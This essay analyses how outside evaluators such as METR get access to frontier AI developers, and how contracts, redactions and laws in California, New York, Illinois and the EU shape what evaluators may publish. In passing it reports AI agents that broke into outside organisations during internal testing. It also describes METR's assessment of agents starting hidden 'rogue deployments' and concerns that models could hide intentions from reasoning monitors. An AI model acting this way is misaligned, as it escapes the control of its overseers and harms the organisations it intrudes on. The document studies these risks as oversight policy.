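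The barrier between researchers worked in March, but in May sensitive data had ended up on the wrong side of a barrier. METR wrote this account itself, although a security firm checked its findings on the first incident and some AI companies suggested minor wording changes before publication. The account supports developers' concern that outsiders can lose material they mean to protect. It also supports embedding evaluators, because the outputs exposed in May would not have been on METR's website if they had never left a developer's network. The drawback is that the developer can then see what the evaluators search for. One remedy would be to let only the developer's security staff read the search records, and not the team under review.

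### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess both its finished models and how it trained them. Six METR employees received this access the following month, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

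The six have company laptops, office space and internal tools. The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) says their access to these tools is roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. Because the comparison is with the risk teams, METR's "employee-like" access may not include everything that someone at Anthropic can see.

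Anthropic intends to let evaluators see many of the details it considers too sensitive to publish, such as those about computing power and training. METR can publish its assessments, subject to redactions, but the arrangement does not give it the power to stop Anthropic from training or releasing a model.

Anthropic's conditions for independence rule out owning shares in the company or depending on it financially or operationally. More than 100 researchers and other specialists had asked for similar conditions in September. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) says that AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators' organisation or have other significant business with it, and that the organisation's pay must not depend on its findings. Even a nonprofit can need a developer's goodwill in less obvious ways. For example, a developer that METR does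 not name had donated the credits stolen in March.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including METR and Apollo, but gave them narrower access. They can use "some of the same internal resources" as its researchers, depending on the evaluation. In its first assessment, METR will set its own priorities but look only at OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access promised by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Narrow access is easier to secure and may be enough to answer a specific question, but it can also keep evaluators from finding problems nobody thought to ask about.

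### Is an evaluator independent if its access can be withdrawn?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, mainly because METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic cannot take away. This objection still applies, although Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the details. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it evaluates. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit.

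Gyges is right about authority. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors, whereas an AI developer can withdraw access it gave voluntarily. The Princeton researchers could examine New Jersey's voting machines only because a judge ordered it. An evaluator that wants to be invited back also has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody asks for leniency.

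None of this makes an evaluator's findings wrong. METR keeps what it has learned even if it loses access, and Anthropic would embarrass itself by publicly ending access it had publicly promised. In November METR openly described how much evidence Anthropic had redacted from its report, which an evaluator anxious to please might have played down. But one report doesn't show what METR would do if a finding put its access at risk. For now, the arrangement provides evidence about what METR has already examined, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will have access next year.

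A contract could make it harder for a developer to withdraw access by setting a fixed term, requiring written reasons for ending access early, and letting the evaluators announce that their access has shrunk. The AI Evaluator Forum wants each developer to host several organisations, so losing one would not end all outside scrutiny. Funding from sources other than AI companies would also help. Personal ties need a different remedy, such as keeping people away from evaluations of their friends' work. Only a legal right of access would prevent a developer from ending the arrangement altogether. Even that may not be enough. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that these evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings carry little weight in the developer's decisions.

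## Agreeing what evaluators of frontier models may publish

An evaluator of a developer's unreleased model can warn the public about it only if the evaluator's agreement with the developer allows this. Developers usually want a nondisclosure agreement before they share anything sensitive, and it may cover the evaluator's findings as well as the developer's files. Contract excerpts OpenAI published in November 2025 show how much such an agreement can restrict. METR's later agreements with developers were looser in most respects, but in November 2026 Anthropic still removed most of the best evidence from a METR report.

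### OpenAI's terms, clause by clause

The excerpts are in an appendix to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). OpenAI calls them illustrative, and they seem to come from more than one contract, because the evaluator is a "Supplier" in two of them and a "Researcher" in the third. An evaluator may therefore have signed only some of these clauses, or negotiated better ones.

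One clause defines confidential information as:

- anything about OpenAI's business, products, technology or research that the evaluator learns while doing the work;
- the evaluator's own "work product", which would include its test results; and
- the terms of the contract.

This definition is much broader than the legal definition of a trade secret, because it makes an evaluator's results confidential even if they would be useless to a competitor. The clause exempts information that is already public, that the evaluator already had, or that it properly received from someone else. Since OpenAI has published these excerpts, evaluators can presumably discuss them, but not the rest of their contracts.

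Another clause lets evaluators use their results for research and academic publication on three conditions. The use must not be commercial, it must not disclose confidential information without OpenAI's written permission, and OpenAI must approve the text in writing before anyone outside sees it. OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the published clauses do not limit its veto to those grounds, set a deadline for its answer or require it to give reasons.

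The same clause makes the outputs of "non-public models" confidential, along with any results an evaluator obtained by using them. A model is non-public if OpenAI has not released it by the evaluator's proposed publication date, so a result can become easier to publish after the model's release. But the definition includes "versions and snapshots", so an evaluator who tested an early version in June cannot assume that they may publish those results once a later version is released in August. OpenAI may never release the helpful-only version, so results from that version could stay confidential indefinitely, although they often show most clearly what a model could do if misused.

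The remaining excerpt ends the duty of confidentiality two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets, which stay confidential as long as they remain trade secrets. Most people will have moved on to newer AI models by then. The exception could also be broad, since even testing procedures may qualify as trade secrets. The excerpt does not specify who decides whether something is still a trade secret.

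Under this excerpt, an evaluator may also include information in a non-commercial publication if OpenAI has approved it or if the information comes from the public version. The evaluator may disclose what a law or court order requires, provided it tries to limit the disclosure and lets OpenAI take part in the proceedings.

### What an evaluator with bad news could do

Suppose an evaluator bound by all these clauses tests a helpful-only model and finds that it gives beginners real help with making a biological weapon. OpenAI thinks its filters will block such help and plans to release the model the following week.

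The evaluator could argue with OpenAI's staff, ask for permission to publish, and decline to work for the company again. After the release, it could run the same tests on the public version. The filters might block the dangerous answers, in which case the evaluator would learn something about the filters but still could not publish the original finding. Even if the public version did answer, the contract would be unclear about whether the evaluator could publish the results. Under the excerpt with the two-year limit, results from a public model would not be confidential, but the publication clause would still require OpenAI's approval.

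The evaluator could not publish the original finding, or give it to a journalist or another AI company, without approval. Nothing in the excerpts allows it to warn a regulator on its own initiative, although a whistleblower law might override the contract. It might not even be able to say that OpenAI had refused permission, because the refusal would be information about OpenAI learned through the work. The public could not tell whether a silent evaluator had found nothing alarming or had been unable to speak.

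There seems to be no public case of OpenAI blocking an evaluator's report, but these terms might prevent an evaluator from revealing one. The company names several reports from METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular that were published after it reviewed them. Prior review can catch factual errors and keep dangerous instructions in a model's raw outputs from being published. A right to correct mistakes and remove specified details would serve both purposes without giving the company a veto over the conclusions.

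The judge in the Wisconsin voting machine case ruled that an opinion formed from secret code was not itself proprietary. OpenAI's definition of confidential information leaves much less room for such a ruling because it includes the evaluator's work product. Roche offered the Tamiflu reviewers similarly broad terms, and they declined to sign. They could ask a regulator for the same trial reports, but an evaluator that declines a developer's terms cannot get an unreleased model elsewhere.

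An evaluator can wait until a model is released and test it without the developer's involvement. METR lists 15 evaluations of models' ability to work autonomously, published between March 2023 and September 2026. Twelve were partnerships with developers. METR did the other three, all of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, without company involvement, so it needed nobody's approval to publish them. METR takes no payment for this work, but it accepts access and free use of models from the companies.

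### The GPT-5 report and the four criteria for redactions

METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, after OpenAI had reviewed and approved it. Lucas Sato of METR later listed in an online discussion what was missing from the public text: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report that METR had given OpenAI on 1 August. He wrote that none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone. He also thought the review was reasonable because METR had not intended the report as "a robust formal oversight artifact".

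An assurance checklist is a set of assumptions that METR asks a developer to confirm, such as that nobody trained the model to hide a dangerous ability. METR used one again that autumn, when Anthropic asked it to review a report on whether two Claude models might sabotage the company's work or otherwise act on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how the two sides worked. Anthropic gave a small METR team its full report and the version it planned to publish, and asked for public comment on the redactions under four headings:

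1. **Scope:** what kind of material Anthropic had removed, and how much.
2. **Justification:** whether METR agreed with Anthropic's public reasons for removing it.
3. **Balance:** whether the redactions weighed Anthropic's legitimate interests fairly against the public's interest in openness.
4. **Materiality:** whether any redaction affected METR's substantive disagreements with the report.

METR found the redactions small and correctly marked. They covered technical details such as how Anthropic filtered its training data and how its models differed between generations. METR agreed that publishing these details could help competitors or people who wanted to misuse the models, and thought readers lost little without them.

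Only one group of redactions was material. Anthropic had removed the evidence METR needed to accept the argument, which showed that Claude Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model and that the slightly newer Opus 4.1 was similar enough for the same conclusions to apply. METR recommended that Anthropic summarize this evidence, without asking it to publish the figures, and the final report described the kind of estimate METR had seen. A redaction can therefore be both material and reasonable if readers learn that it exists and someone they trust has checked the redacted material.

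The checklist also showed why a company's assurances need checking. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure could teach a model to leave bad intentions out of its reasoning, making the model harder to monitor. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR could not publish Anthropic's answers, and had interviewed only one employee to check them when the review came out.

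Anthropic reviewed METR's own text before publication under a mutual nondisclosure agreement. The two sides informally agreed that Anthropic would look for leaks and would not judge the conclusions, and Anthropic made no changes. This was fairer to METR than a general right of approval, but METR had to rely on Anthropic's goodwill to keep the review within limits that a contract could have guaranteed.

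### Evidence that never entered the report

The four criteria apply to text that a company has removed from a report. If a company leaves evidence out of the report from the start, there is nothing to mark as redacted.

In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, again from an unredacted copy, and included a section on the redactions. Two months later it reviewed a different report, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that this report contained no specific redactions. But Anthropic's report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published it. A reader who knew only that METR had not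 objected to any redactions could have thought the report was more open than it was.

The confidential evidence was also weak. In the same May review, METR (2026) found that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to show much about the overall risk, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's report alone. Publishing the full survey might have let outsiders find these faults, but would not have fixed them.

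METR published both the original review and an updated one that accounted for changes Anthropic planned to make. Readers could therefore see the problems in the first version, which a company might prefer to correct quietly during pre-publication review.

### Four companies and a silent exit

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, also published in May 2026, examines whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company let METR test its most capable internal models, read their full reasoning and see non-public information about how staff used and monitored them. METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but could not have made them hard to shut down.

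METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then approved the non-public information that METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve that report as a whole. They received a draft as a courtesy a week before publication, and METR made minor corrections and additions in response. METR considered this a clear improvement on earlier arrangements in which it had to submit certain reports for approval.

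The companies had other ways to limit what the public learned. Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave the project without METR announcing its departure. Readers know which four companies stayed, but could not have known if a fifth had left after seeing an unflattering draft. A company that stayed could redact or anonymise non-public information about itself. METR mentioned this only when it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions, so some interesting supporting details were removed without notice.

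METR also said it held back because it needed good working relationships with the companies. It pushed back only on redactions that cleared "a relatively high bar", avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither easy to defend nor important to its conclusions. METR stands by its conclusions, and each decision may have been sensible, but together they probably made the public report more favorable to the companies than one by an evaluator with a legal right to return would have been.

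### A veto that Anthropic did not use

The agreement for METR's next published review had stricter written terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and METR changed some wording and improved a method in response to the company's comments but changed no conclusions. The reviewers started work before Anthropic announced its employee-like access for METR, and had seen only the company's internal risk report.

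Jurkovic and colleagues tended to agree that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence implied. The public report alone would have given readers too favourable a view, and they learned this only because Anthropic allowed a critical review to appear.

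That is good evidence of how Anthropic behaved on this occasion. But even an unused veto can influence a report, since an evaluator may soften a draft to make sure it is published. And if Anthropic had blocked the review, the statement disclosing the veto would not have been published either.

Anthropic gave up the veto in its new arrangement with METR, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). EconoTimes reported that Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. The table compares the five main agreements. "Not stated" means that METR and the company have not described a rule on that point.

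| METR publication | Could a company veto it? | Could a company redact it? | Did readers have to learn of redactions? | Could a company leave unannounced? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 report, August 2025 | Yes, OpenAI had to approve it | Yes; METR staff listed three omissions afterwards | Not stated | Not stated |
| Review of sabotage report, October 2025 | Anthropic reviewed it, by informal understanding only for leaks | Same review; no changes | Not stated for METR's text; METR commented on redactions in Anthropic's | Not stated |
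| Four-company report, May 2026 | No | Yes, non-public information about itself | Only if METR thought them highly relevant | Yes, until it approved the use of its information |
| Misalignment review, 20 October 2026 | Yes | Yes, any part; no redactions | Not stated; METR disclosed that there were none | Not stated, but a veto could have had the same effect |
| Acceleration assessment, 5 November 2026 | No, under the new arrangement | Yes, any non-public information | METR had the right to disclose them and say whether its findings depended on them | Not stated |

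The terms did not improve steadily. Anthropic had a veto over the October review, which it had not had over the May report, but it removed nothing. In November it had no veto, yet it made by far the largest redactions.

### What METR found at Anthropic in November

The assessment of 5 November covered how much faster Anthropic's models were improving than before, and how much of the change was due to AI doing part of the research. If AI speeds up the development of better AI, progress could keep accelerating and leave people less time to make each model safe.

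According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They also saw forecasts for a future model and Anthropic's analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work.

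METR's main conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR's staff did not all agree.

The main published evidence is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. METR found that Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

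The estimate depends on the method of analysis. Other reasonable choices gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this last figure is lower either because Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because its models may be less tuned to the tests than its competitors'. The tests are also becoming too easy for the best models, and progress on well-specified tasks may not carry over to messier work.

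METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI had caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, but was very unsure of the figure. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon do so.

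### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information without METR's agreement, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers move faster. METR's report includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the withheld items included:

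- key intermediate measures;
- estimates of algorithmic progress, meaning improvement that comes from better methods rather than more computing power; and
- details of forecasts and of bottlenecks that might slow the research down.

METR reported that it saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, which is one of the most worrying statements in the assessment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic removed the analysis of the bottlenecks. Readers therefore cannot check whether METR overlooked or underestimated one.

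These redactions are much harder to assess against the four criteria from 2025 than the earlier ones. They were extensive and plainly material. Anthropic's justification is plausible, because a competitor could decide where to invest if it knew which methods were working and what was holding the research back. But withholding this information serves both safety and Anthropic's commercial interests. If rival developers move faster, society has less time to prepare, and Anthropic loses its lead. Because Anthropic gave a single explanation for all the redactions, readers cannot tell which ones it would have made without a commercial interest in them.

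Only Anthropic and METR know the details needed to judge whether Anthropic struck a fair balance. METR wrote that the public has to rely on METR's judgment more than would be ideal. It added that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect, but said its descriptions covered every redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

Publishing everything would not have settled the main question. METR explains that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain how to read it. This ambiguity makes the redactions more serious in one respect, because other experts might have reached a different conclusion if they had seen the same files. Had the evidence clearly pointed one way, most of them would have agreed with the result a competent evaluator reported.

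Anthropic also cancelled one of METR's checks partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR had planned to examine how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. A company that says it puts safety first could have used an independent figure to support that claim. METR was free to report the cancellation, so readers at least know that nobody outside the company has verified the split.

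### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The same day, METR published a second document, about the section on automated research in Anthropic's August risk report. METR had read both the public and private versions of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the public version said AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But that version also included the sentence "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

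METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators pointed to a speed-up of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". According to Chan and Huamani, it also concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

The public wording was defensible, since Anthropic's best estimate was below 2. But "not yet" would also have described an estimate of 1.2, so readers could not tell how close the estimate was to 2, or that Anthropic thought it might already have passed that mark. With a black bar, readers would have known that something was missing, whereas this sentence looked complete. The European Commission's guidance for online platforms has a similar weakness, because it sometimes allows platforms to paraphrase confidential text.

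The difference affected how seriously readers would take Anthropic's own warning system. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models it had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who had not carried out the assessment, went further, writing in a passage Mowshowitz quotes that Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" threshold seemed to have been crossed already.

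Anthropic could have redacted METR's comparison of the public and private versions of its report, because one version was private. It let METR publish the comparison even though, according to Chan and Huamani, it planned to start selling shares to the public later that month. Readers of the public report had no reason to look for a gap between the versions, but an outside reader who had both found it within a few months.

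### More candour, or more trust?

The November assessment can be seen as a large step forward. A year earlier, METR was reviewing a report that Anthropic wrote, relying mostly on documents that Anthropic chose. Now its staff could ask their own questions inside the company for 11 weeks and publish an answer that contradicted the company's public statement. Chan and Huamani note that, until then, most information about the technology and its risks had come from AI companies. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for allowing the investigation and would have liked fewer redactions, but accepts them if there was no other way to get the report.

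METR also gave readers several reasons to believe it. It disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. It published the weaknesses of its estimate and explained how the true figure could be higher or lower. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration.

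On a less favourable view, the public has gone from trusting Anthropic's account of its own research before November to trusting METR's account of evidence that Anthropic removed. METR acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Since it had admitted to some restraint in May for the sake of its relationships, readers have reason to wonder how firmly it objected in November. They can see which subjects Anthropic removed, but not which removals METR opposed or what it gave up in exchange.

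Both views are right about part of the report. The published index supports METR's finding that progress had sped up, and anyone can examine it and argue about whether 1.4 or 1.9 is the better figure. METR's findings about bottlenecks and about how much of the acceleration came from AI matter most for predicting what happens next, but they depend much more on unpublished evidence. Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the unpublished case for acceleration is stronger than the published one. He may be right, but METR's remark about multiple interpretations is a reason for caution, and nobody outside the two organisations can settle the question from the published text.

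A legislature might be able to examine the unpublished evidence. Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic, and suggests that members should want to see the full report. Congress could read the evidence without publishing it, so competitors need not see it, and members could bring in other experts to test METR's interpretation. A subpoena would also cover material that Anthropic never showed METR, such as the figures for the cancelled check on computing power.

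## Writing redaction rules into AI law

A subpoena might bring Anthropic's unpublished evidence to Congress once, but a statute can set disclosure terms for every large developer in advance. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed such laws, and each lets developers keep trade secrets out of what they publish. EU officials can get the full text, but none of the three states gives its officials an explicit right to it.

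### The rules in California, New York and the EU

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. According to the unofficial copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. With each new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say to what extent outside evaluators took part, though the law does not expressly require it to use any.

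New York's RAISE Act imposes almost the same duties. The governor signed it in December 2025 and a rewritten version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give regulators technical documentation on request and to publish a summary of their training data. Most of the detail on safety is in the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which developers can choose to sign. Everything else in the table is already law.

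| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Act: enforceable against model developers since August 2026. Code: voluntary |
| Grounds for withholding text | Trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, US national security, compliance with other laws | The same | Act: trade secrets and confidential business information. Code: protecting safety and security measures, and sensitive commercial information |
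| Justification | Developer describes what kind of material is missing and why, as far as the secret allows | The same | None specified for readers |
| Who receives the full version | Nobody has an explicit right to it | The same | The Commission's AI Office: safety reports under the code, technical documentation on request under the Act |
| Who may challenge a redaction | No set procedure; the Attorney General can sue over a non-compliant document | The same | No set procedure for the public; the Commission can demand documents |
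| How long the developer keeps the full text | Five years | Five years | Ten years after release for model documentation, under the code |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | For breaches of the Act, 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

None of these laws sets a separate penalty for an unjustified redaction. In California, the Attorney General would have to argue that a redaction was not "necessary" to protect one of the listed interests and that the published document therefore broke the law. The fine for one violation cannot exceed 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue.

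The developer must explain each redaction only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", and it keeps the full text itself. That text could be useful in a lawsuit if a court ordered the developer to produce it, but the Attorney General would need a reason to sue before reading it. That reason would most likely come from an employee. In California, developers may not stop staff who handle these risks from reporting a suspected violation to the Attorney General. The protection covers "an employee", so it probably leaves out people who work for an outside evaluator.

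The first version of New York's RAISE Act was stronger than the final text. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that the first version gave the state's homeland security division and attorney general the right to see unredacted safety protocols and required a yearly independent audit. The final text dropped both provisions, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) notes that it also omits whistleblower protections.

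New York could recover some of this without a new law. The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* says that a new office in the Department of Financial Services may consider further reporting or publication requirements, including requiring developers to send it their frameworks. The office could try to require complete copies, although a developer might argue that the Act's redaction clause rules this out.

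### What the state redaction rules don't reach

The state rules apply to documents developers publish to comply with the law. They would not have limited what Anthropic removed from METR's November assessment, because METR published that report itself under an agreement with the company. An evaluator's right to publish still depends on its contract.

Developers also only have to publish summaries of their risk assessments, so a company can leave out an awkward result without making a redaction that it would have to explain.

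Both states partly address this by banning materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. Anthropic's public statement that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", would probably qualify for this exemption even if the ban covered it, because the company's central estimate was just below 2. The ban is more useful against a company whose private assessment contradicts what it publishes, but only if someone can obtain that assessment.

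### Illinois: an auditor reads what the state cannot

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of large AI developers. Its governor signed the law on 7 July 2026, and the audits start in 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Each developer must hire an auditor every year to check whether it complies with the law's rules on safety frameworks, risk summaries and redactions.

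The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a developer to give its auditor everything reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read files on its premises, restrict note-taking and copying, and impose confidentiality. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The Act refers to "materials" and does not mention access to the model, so an auditor can probably check that a developer ran the tests it promised, but may not be able to repeat them.

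Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the complete report, although the developer must keep it for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. Legislators evidently expected that officials might obtain a complete report, because another clause exempts any "in the possession of" the state from public records requests.

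This arrangement is odd because a private firm that the developer chose and paid can see files that the Attorney General cannot demand. The FTC at least had the full assessments of Facebook's privacy programme, even if it did little with them. Still, someone outside the company will now compare the public and private versions every year. If a developer has redacted far more than the law allows, the auditor has to report this as a deviation, and none of the permitted grounds for redaction would seem to justify hiding that finding.

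Hattingh doubts that such auditors will do much about redactions. Disputing a trade secret claim takes evidence and legal argument, and an auditor with a much broader job may lack the interest or expertise to do it.

Other states have considered similar rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the Illinois one. According to Hattingh's 2025 description, the Michigan bill would require a yearly audit and let the attorney general request the unredacted safety protocol. Illinois's bill also contained that right in 2025, but the right has since disappeared there, as it has in New York.

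### The Commission's powers and their first use

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, impose fines, and test the models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. An implementing regulation, in force since 10 August, governs how the Commission gets access, selects the experts and protects confidential information, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

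The final regulation, published on EUR-Lex, requires the Commission to specify the technical means and conditions of access. The law firm CMS reported that an earlier draft would have let the Commission require access through APIs, source code, model weights and the servers that host a model. According to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*, the draft added no duties for developers and only set out how the Commission would use its existing powers.

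METR's access to Anthropic depends on Anthropic's continued consent, but a developer that refuses the Commission access risks a fine. Independent experts could therefore study a model against its developer's wishes. But they would work for the Commission and would have no evident right to publish their findings.

The AI Office has started by requesting information from OpenAI and Anthropic. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, says the requests followed the summer's incidents in which the companies' agents broke into outside organisations. The office had judged that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient.

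Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the European Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies on 6 December and could open formal investigations that month. There seems to be no public record yet of the Commission compelling a developer to let it test a model.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents at all (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). One difficulty is that the Act applies to companies "placing on the market" models in the EU, wording that the July 2026 amendments kept (Osborne Clarke, 2026, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*). The agents were being tested inside the companies when they broke out. If the Act does not cover internal testing, the Commission's powers may start too late for some of the risks that evaluators most want to examine.

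### Does Article 78 hamper regulators?

Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to keep confidential the trade secrets and other business information they obtain under the Act. It also allows them to request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and exercising their powers.

Ian Gauci, a lawyer in Malta, argues in *Secrecy Without Oversight* that this gives companies too much room to obstruct. He writes that the Act does not define "strictly necessary", so a regulator may have to fight for material before it can read it, while a company can claim secrecy with little evidence. The Act also does not specify how to settle such a dispute, he writes. Gauci proposes giving companies 30 days to substantiate a claim. If they failed, the regulator would automatically get to see the material in a secure setting.

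Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, read Article 78 more favourably. They distinguish what the Act requires developers to tell regulators, companies that build on their models, and the public. Regulators get the most detail, and Article 78 protects it once they have it. The article also incorporates the limits of the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, which permits disclosure that EU law requires. On this reading, Article 78 mainly governs how officials handle secrets, and a developer cannot use it to refuse a request outright.

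Margoni and King's reading seems right for frontier models, since the Act lets the Commission fine a developer that withholds documents or access. Gauci gives no example of a company using Article 78 to defeat a request. But a developer could still use it to delay a request by arguing in court that the request went beyond what was strictly necessary. The replies from OpenAI and Anthropic are the first good chance to see whether developers will try this.

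Article 78 probably does more to limit what the public learns. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish their audits, but the AI Act doesn't require the Commission to publish its tests of a model. If the Commission's experts found a serious weakness, the article would restrict how much of their evidence officials could release.

### Hattingh's two proposals

Hattingh criticised drafts of the state laws in September 2025 and proposed two changes, neither of which California, New York or Illinois has adopted.

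The first is a public-interest limit on trade secrecy. A developer could not redact a trade secret if disclosing it was necessary to "reasonably inform the public" about a model's catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them. It could still redact text to protect security or public safety. Legislators could add fixed rules where they already know whether information should be disclosed, such as a rule that model weights always stay secret.

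Hattingh gives the example of a new testing method so simple that a competitor could copy it from a description of its basic idea. Present laws allow a developer to redact the whole method, but the proposed limit would require the developer to consider whether readers could understand the risk without knowing how the test worked. Sometimes they could, if the developer published the results and a qualified outsider confirmed that the test was sound.

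The second proposal is a procedure for contesting redactions:

1. The developer sends the attorney general its redactions and the reasons for them.
2. The attorney general assesses them against the legal standard.
3. If the attorney general objects, the developer can defend the redaction or suggest another way to inform the public.
4. The developer publishes the revised document.

Hattingh leaves open whether review should be compulsory, how heavy the developer's burden of proof should be, and whether an independent agency should replace the attorney general.

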